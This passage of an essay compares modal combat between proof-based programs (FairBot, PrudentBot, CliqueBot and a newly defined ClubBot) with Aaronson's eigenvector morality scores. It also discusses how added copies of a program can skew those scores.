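| One extra CooperateBot | 1 | 1.667 | 0.333 | −1 |
| Two extra CooperateBots | 1 | 1.586 | −0.172 | −1 |
| One extra DefectBot | 1 | 2.333 | 1.667 | −1 |

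With two extra CooperateBots, PrudentBot counts as slightly immoral, and FairBot loses credit for cooperating with it. With two extra DefectBots, the updates never settle, and CooperateBot's score is positive in odd rounds and negative in even ones. The programs still treat one another the same way in all these cases, because a modal agent's move depends only on its own rule and its opponent's.

The payoffs and the scores differ on CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues compare it to a cold virus, which nobody owes any consideration, while eigenjesus always ranks it at the top. No calculation can settle this, because each scoring rule already has an answer built in.

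### Moves and grades

The two methods do different jobs. Modal combat works out what the players do, and the eigenvector grades what they have done.

| | Modal combat | Eigenvector score |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The programs' rules | A record of moves |
| Output | The moves | A grade for each player |
| Equations | Logical | Linear |
| Possible values | True or false | Any real number |

The two calculations are still similar. The table of worlds starts with every boxed formula true, Aaronson's method starts with everyone having a positive score, and both compute new results from earlier ones. But the table of worlds reaches its final row after a known number of steps, while the scores usually approach their final values without reaching them. If all scores start equal, PrudentBot's eigenjesus score is 37/60 of CooperateBot's after four rounds, or about 0.617, and no later round gives the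 exact final ratio.

The starting points also differ in status, because the boxed formulas are true at world 0 by definition, whereas the starting credit is a convention that also determines the sign of the scores. A score of 0 for everyone also solves the linear equations, so the method has to exclude it by definition. FairBot's equation against its own copy, p ↔ □p, has only one solution.

The comment about moral agents cooperating with moral agents describes Aaronson's definition well but FairBot less well. FairBot cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it, whether or not they are moral. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with DefectBot.

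### What guarantees a single answer

In modal combat, the guarantee holds only because the definition of a modal agent requires every reference to the opponent's moves to be inside a box. Each programmer can meet this requirement alone, without knowing who else will play.

To guarantee eigenjesus a single answer, the Perron–Frobenius theorem requires a chain of cooperation from each player to every other. No player can ensure this alone. The four programs don't meet the condition, because DefectBot cooperates with nobody. They still get a single answer because the other three are connected and DefectBot's score is 0.

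The methods also handle negation differently. Eigenmoses uses negative entries to express disapproval, and so loses the theorem's guarantee. A modal agent can use "not" freely because each boxed formula changes truth value at most once as the worlds go up, so reversals eventually stop. A linear update has no similar limit on how often the scores change sign.

### Cooperating with cooperators

Unlike FairBot, PrudentBot checks how its opponent treats a single third party, DefectBot, whereas the eigenvector scores depend on how a player treats everyone in the field.

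A modal agent could run more tests, for example by also requiring its opponent to cooperate with CooperateBot. But a rule like "cooperate with those who cooperate with cooperators" refers to all possible programs, so it needs quantifiers, which GL lacks. Barasz and colleagues left open whether there are tractable ways to study agents that use quantifiers.

At least one such agent is tractable. Consider a program, here called ClubBot, that follows this rule:

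ClubBot(Z) = C ↔ □ for every Y, if ClubBot(Y) = C, then Z(Y) = C.

ClubBot's club is the set of programs it cooperates with. It admits a program Z if PA proves that Z cooperates with every member. This rule refers to ClubBot itself, which the diagonal lemma allows, and to every member of the club, which arithmetic can express by quantifying over code numbers. ClubBot does not appear in the 2014 paper, but that paper's methods are enough to work out its moves.

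- *Its own copy.* ClubBot cooperates with everyone ClubBot cooperates with. This is a tautology, so PA proves it, and ClubBot is a member of its own club.
- *CooperateBot.* PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, so it is a member.
- *DefectBot.* ClubBot would admit DefectBot only if PA proved that the club had no members. PA proves that ClubBot is one, so if PA is consistent, ClubBot defects.
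- *PrudentBot.* PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, which is a member. If PA is sound, it doesn't prove otherwise, so ClubBot defects. PrudentBot then finds no proof that ClubBot cooperates, and defects too.

FairBot's case needs Löb's theorem. Let P be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with every member".

1. Suppose PA proves P. Then FairBot is a member, and PA can verify this.
2. By the rule, any member Y provably cooperates with every member. So Y provably cooperates with FairBot.
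3. FairBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with it, so it cooperates with Y. This holds for every member, so P is true.
4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, it proves P.

ClubBot therefore cooperates with FairBot, and FairBot finds a proof of this and cooperates in return. ClubBot is also unexploitable if PA is sound. It belongs to its own club, so PA proves that every other member cooperates with it.

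Among the four original programs, the club consists of CooperateBot and FairBot, which tie for the top eigenjesus score. But ClubBot's rule puts it at a disadvantage. In a field of all five programs, it earns 11 points, while FairBot and PrudentBot earn 13 each. If ClubBot and PrudentBot could cooperate, each would earn 2 more.

Aaronson's full definition also requires a moral person to refuse to cooperate with immoral people. We can add this to the rule by requiring Z to cooperate with members *and only* members. The new program still cooperates with its own copy, but it no longer admits any of the four. CooperateBot fails because it cooperates with DefectBot, FairBot because it cooperates with CooperateBot, and PrudentBot because it cooperates with FairBot. The only members left are programs that provably behave exactly like the new program, which is therefore a CliqueBot that compares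 behaviour instead of text.

Eigenmoses starts from the same definition and gives FairBot the highest score. Its scores are real numbers, so cooperating with one questionable player lowers a program's score without reducing it to zero. Under a true-or-false condition, one such exception excludes the program.

The agent that Barasz and colleagues had in mind, which cooperates only with opponents it can prove unexploitable, would exclude CooperateBot, whereas ClubBot excludes PrudentBot for exploiting CooperateBot. Their agent is also harder to define. Whether a program is unexploitable depends on the moves of every possible opponent, and when the players are formulas of arithmetic, there is no general way to express in PA that an arbitrary player's sentence is true. ClubBot's rule avoids this problem because it refers only to the moves of ClubBot and the program it is judging. The problem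 also doesn't arise for programs that always finish. For example, PA+1 can prove that no such program exploits a FairBot with a limited search.

### Hostile groups and extra copies

A commenter, MadRocketSci, asked Aaronson why one of two groups should count as moral if both are internally running the same sort of program. Two groups of CliqueBots with different texts fit this description literally, and the larger group still gets the higher eigenvector score.

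Modal combat doesn't grade programs, so it doesn't favour either group, but it doesn't reconcile them either. Modal agents can fail to cooperate because their standards differ, though not because they are worded differently. For example, ClubBot and PrudentBot defect against each other, although each cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot.

One of Aaronson's commenters proposed computing a separate score from each player's point of view, assuming at the start that the player and anyone who cooperates with it are moral. FairBot's rule resembles the first step of this calculation. If two groups were hostile to each other, each would rate itself good and the other bad. These scores describe the situation accurately, but they don't provide the single ranking that the method was meant to produce.

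Scores that depend on group size can be manipulated. MadRocketSci described bots that set up endless websites linking to one another, which a ranking like PageRank would treat as authorities. Another commenter pointed out that ordinary voting is protected from this trick because new people are hard to create. Modal combat lacks that protection, since programs are easy to copy. The table shows the eigenjesus scores when copies of CliqueBot join the four original programs, again with CooperateBot's score set to 1. DefectBot's score is always 0.

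| Copies of CliqueBot | CooperateBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Each CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.618 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.113 | 0.013 | 0.888 |

Two copies of CliqueBot get no credit, because their eigenvalue of 2 is below the other programs' 2.618. A third copy raises it to 3, and all three then get as much credit as PrudentBot. CooperateBot still gets the most because it cooperates with the CliqueBots, even though they defect against it. With ten copies, FairBot and PrudentBot get almost no credit because they refuse to cooperate with programs that defect against them.

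The same copies have no effect on any existing match in modal combat. A program also gains nothing by pretending to be cooperative, because FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the program will cooperate with it.

Another commenter, Rahul, argued that PageRank works because people mostly make links for reasons other than ranking pages, and that a network that existed only to produce ratings would be easier to distort. Aaronson agreed that this was extremely important, and considered it the biggest difficulty for his proposal to use the same mathematics to find trusted experts. The problem also applies to eigenmorality. The players in Singer-Clark's tournament weren't trying to look moral, but a player who wanted a high eigenjesus score would cooperate with everyone.

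Modal combat and eigenvector scores also need different information. FairBot needs its opponent's complete code and enough time to search for proofs, but no record of past behaviour. An eigenvector score needs no code, so it can grade people or programs whose workings are secret. But it needs a record of how everyone has treated everyone else, which doesn't show what a player would do in a new situation.

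### Letting a program act on a score

Suppose a program cooperates if and only if its opponent's eigenvector score, such as eigenjesus, is above 0. The program's moves then depend on scores that themselves depend on the moves.

This restores the circularity that the boxes had removed. If two copies of the program cooperate with each other and with themselves, both scores are positive, so they should cooperate. If they never cooperate, both scores are 0, so they should defect. Both outcomes are consistent, as they were for "I cooperate if and only if you cooperate". A program that cooperates only with players whose score is 0 has no consistent outcome against a copy of itself.

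Using scores from earlier rounds would avoid the circularity, since the moves behind those scores have already happened. But a single round has no earlier scores to use, and in repeated play someone still has to decide how to treat newcomers.

Another solution is to put the score inside a box (□). ScoreBot cooperates with a player if PA proves that the player's eigenjesus score is above 0. With a fixed list of players, there are only finitely many possible tables of moves, so a GL formula can list the ones that give a player a positive score. The rule must also specify what happens if a table gives no clear score. If the other players are modal agents or have provably fixed moves, each row in the table of worlds can be filled in only one way, so there is a single outcome. When two ScoreBots are the only players, the equation is p ↔ □p, and they cooperate by Löb's theorem.

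In a field with the four original programs, ScoreBot makes the same moves as FairBot. PA proves that CooperateBot, FairBot, PrudentBot and ScoreBot each cooperate with a program whose score is positive, which makes their own scores positive. DefectBot's score is 0, so ScoreBot defects against it.

If five copies of CliqueBot join this field, however, ScoreBot cooperates with all of them. The CliqueBots' eigenvalue is 5, and that of the four cooperative programs can't exceed 4, so PA proves that every CliqueBot has a positive score. The CliqueBots defect against ScoreBot, which gets 0 from each of them. With only two copies, their scores would be 0 and ScoreBot would defect against them. Someone could therefore exploit ScoreBot just by entering more copies of a program.

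Adding FairBot's condition would prevent this. The program would then cooperate only if it proved both that its opponent has a positive score and that the opponent cooperates with it, so it would be unexploitable if PA is sound. But it would need every player's code to choose a move against one of them, and a newcomer could still change the outcome of a match between two others.
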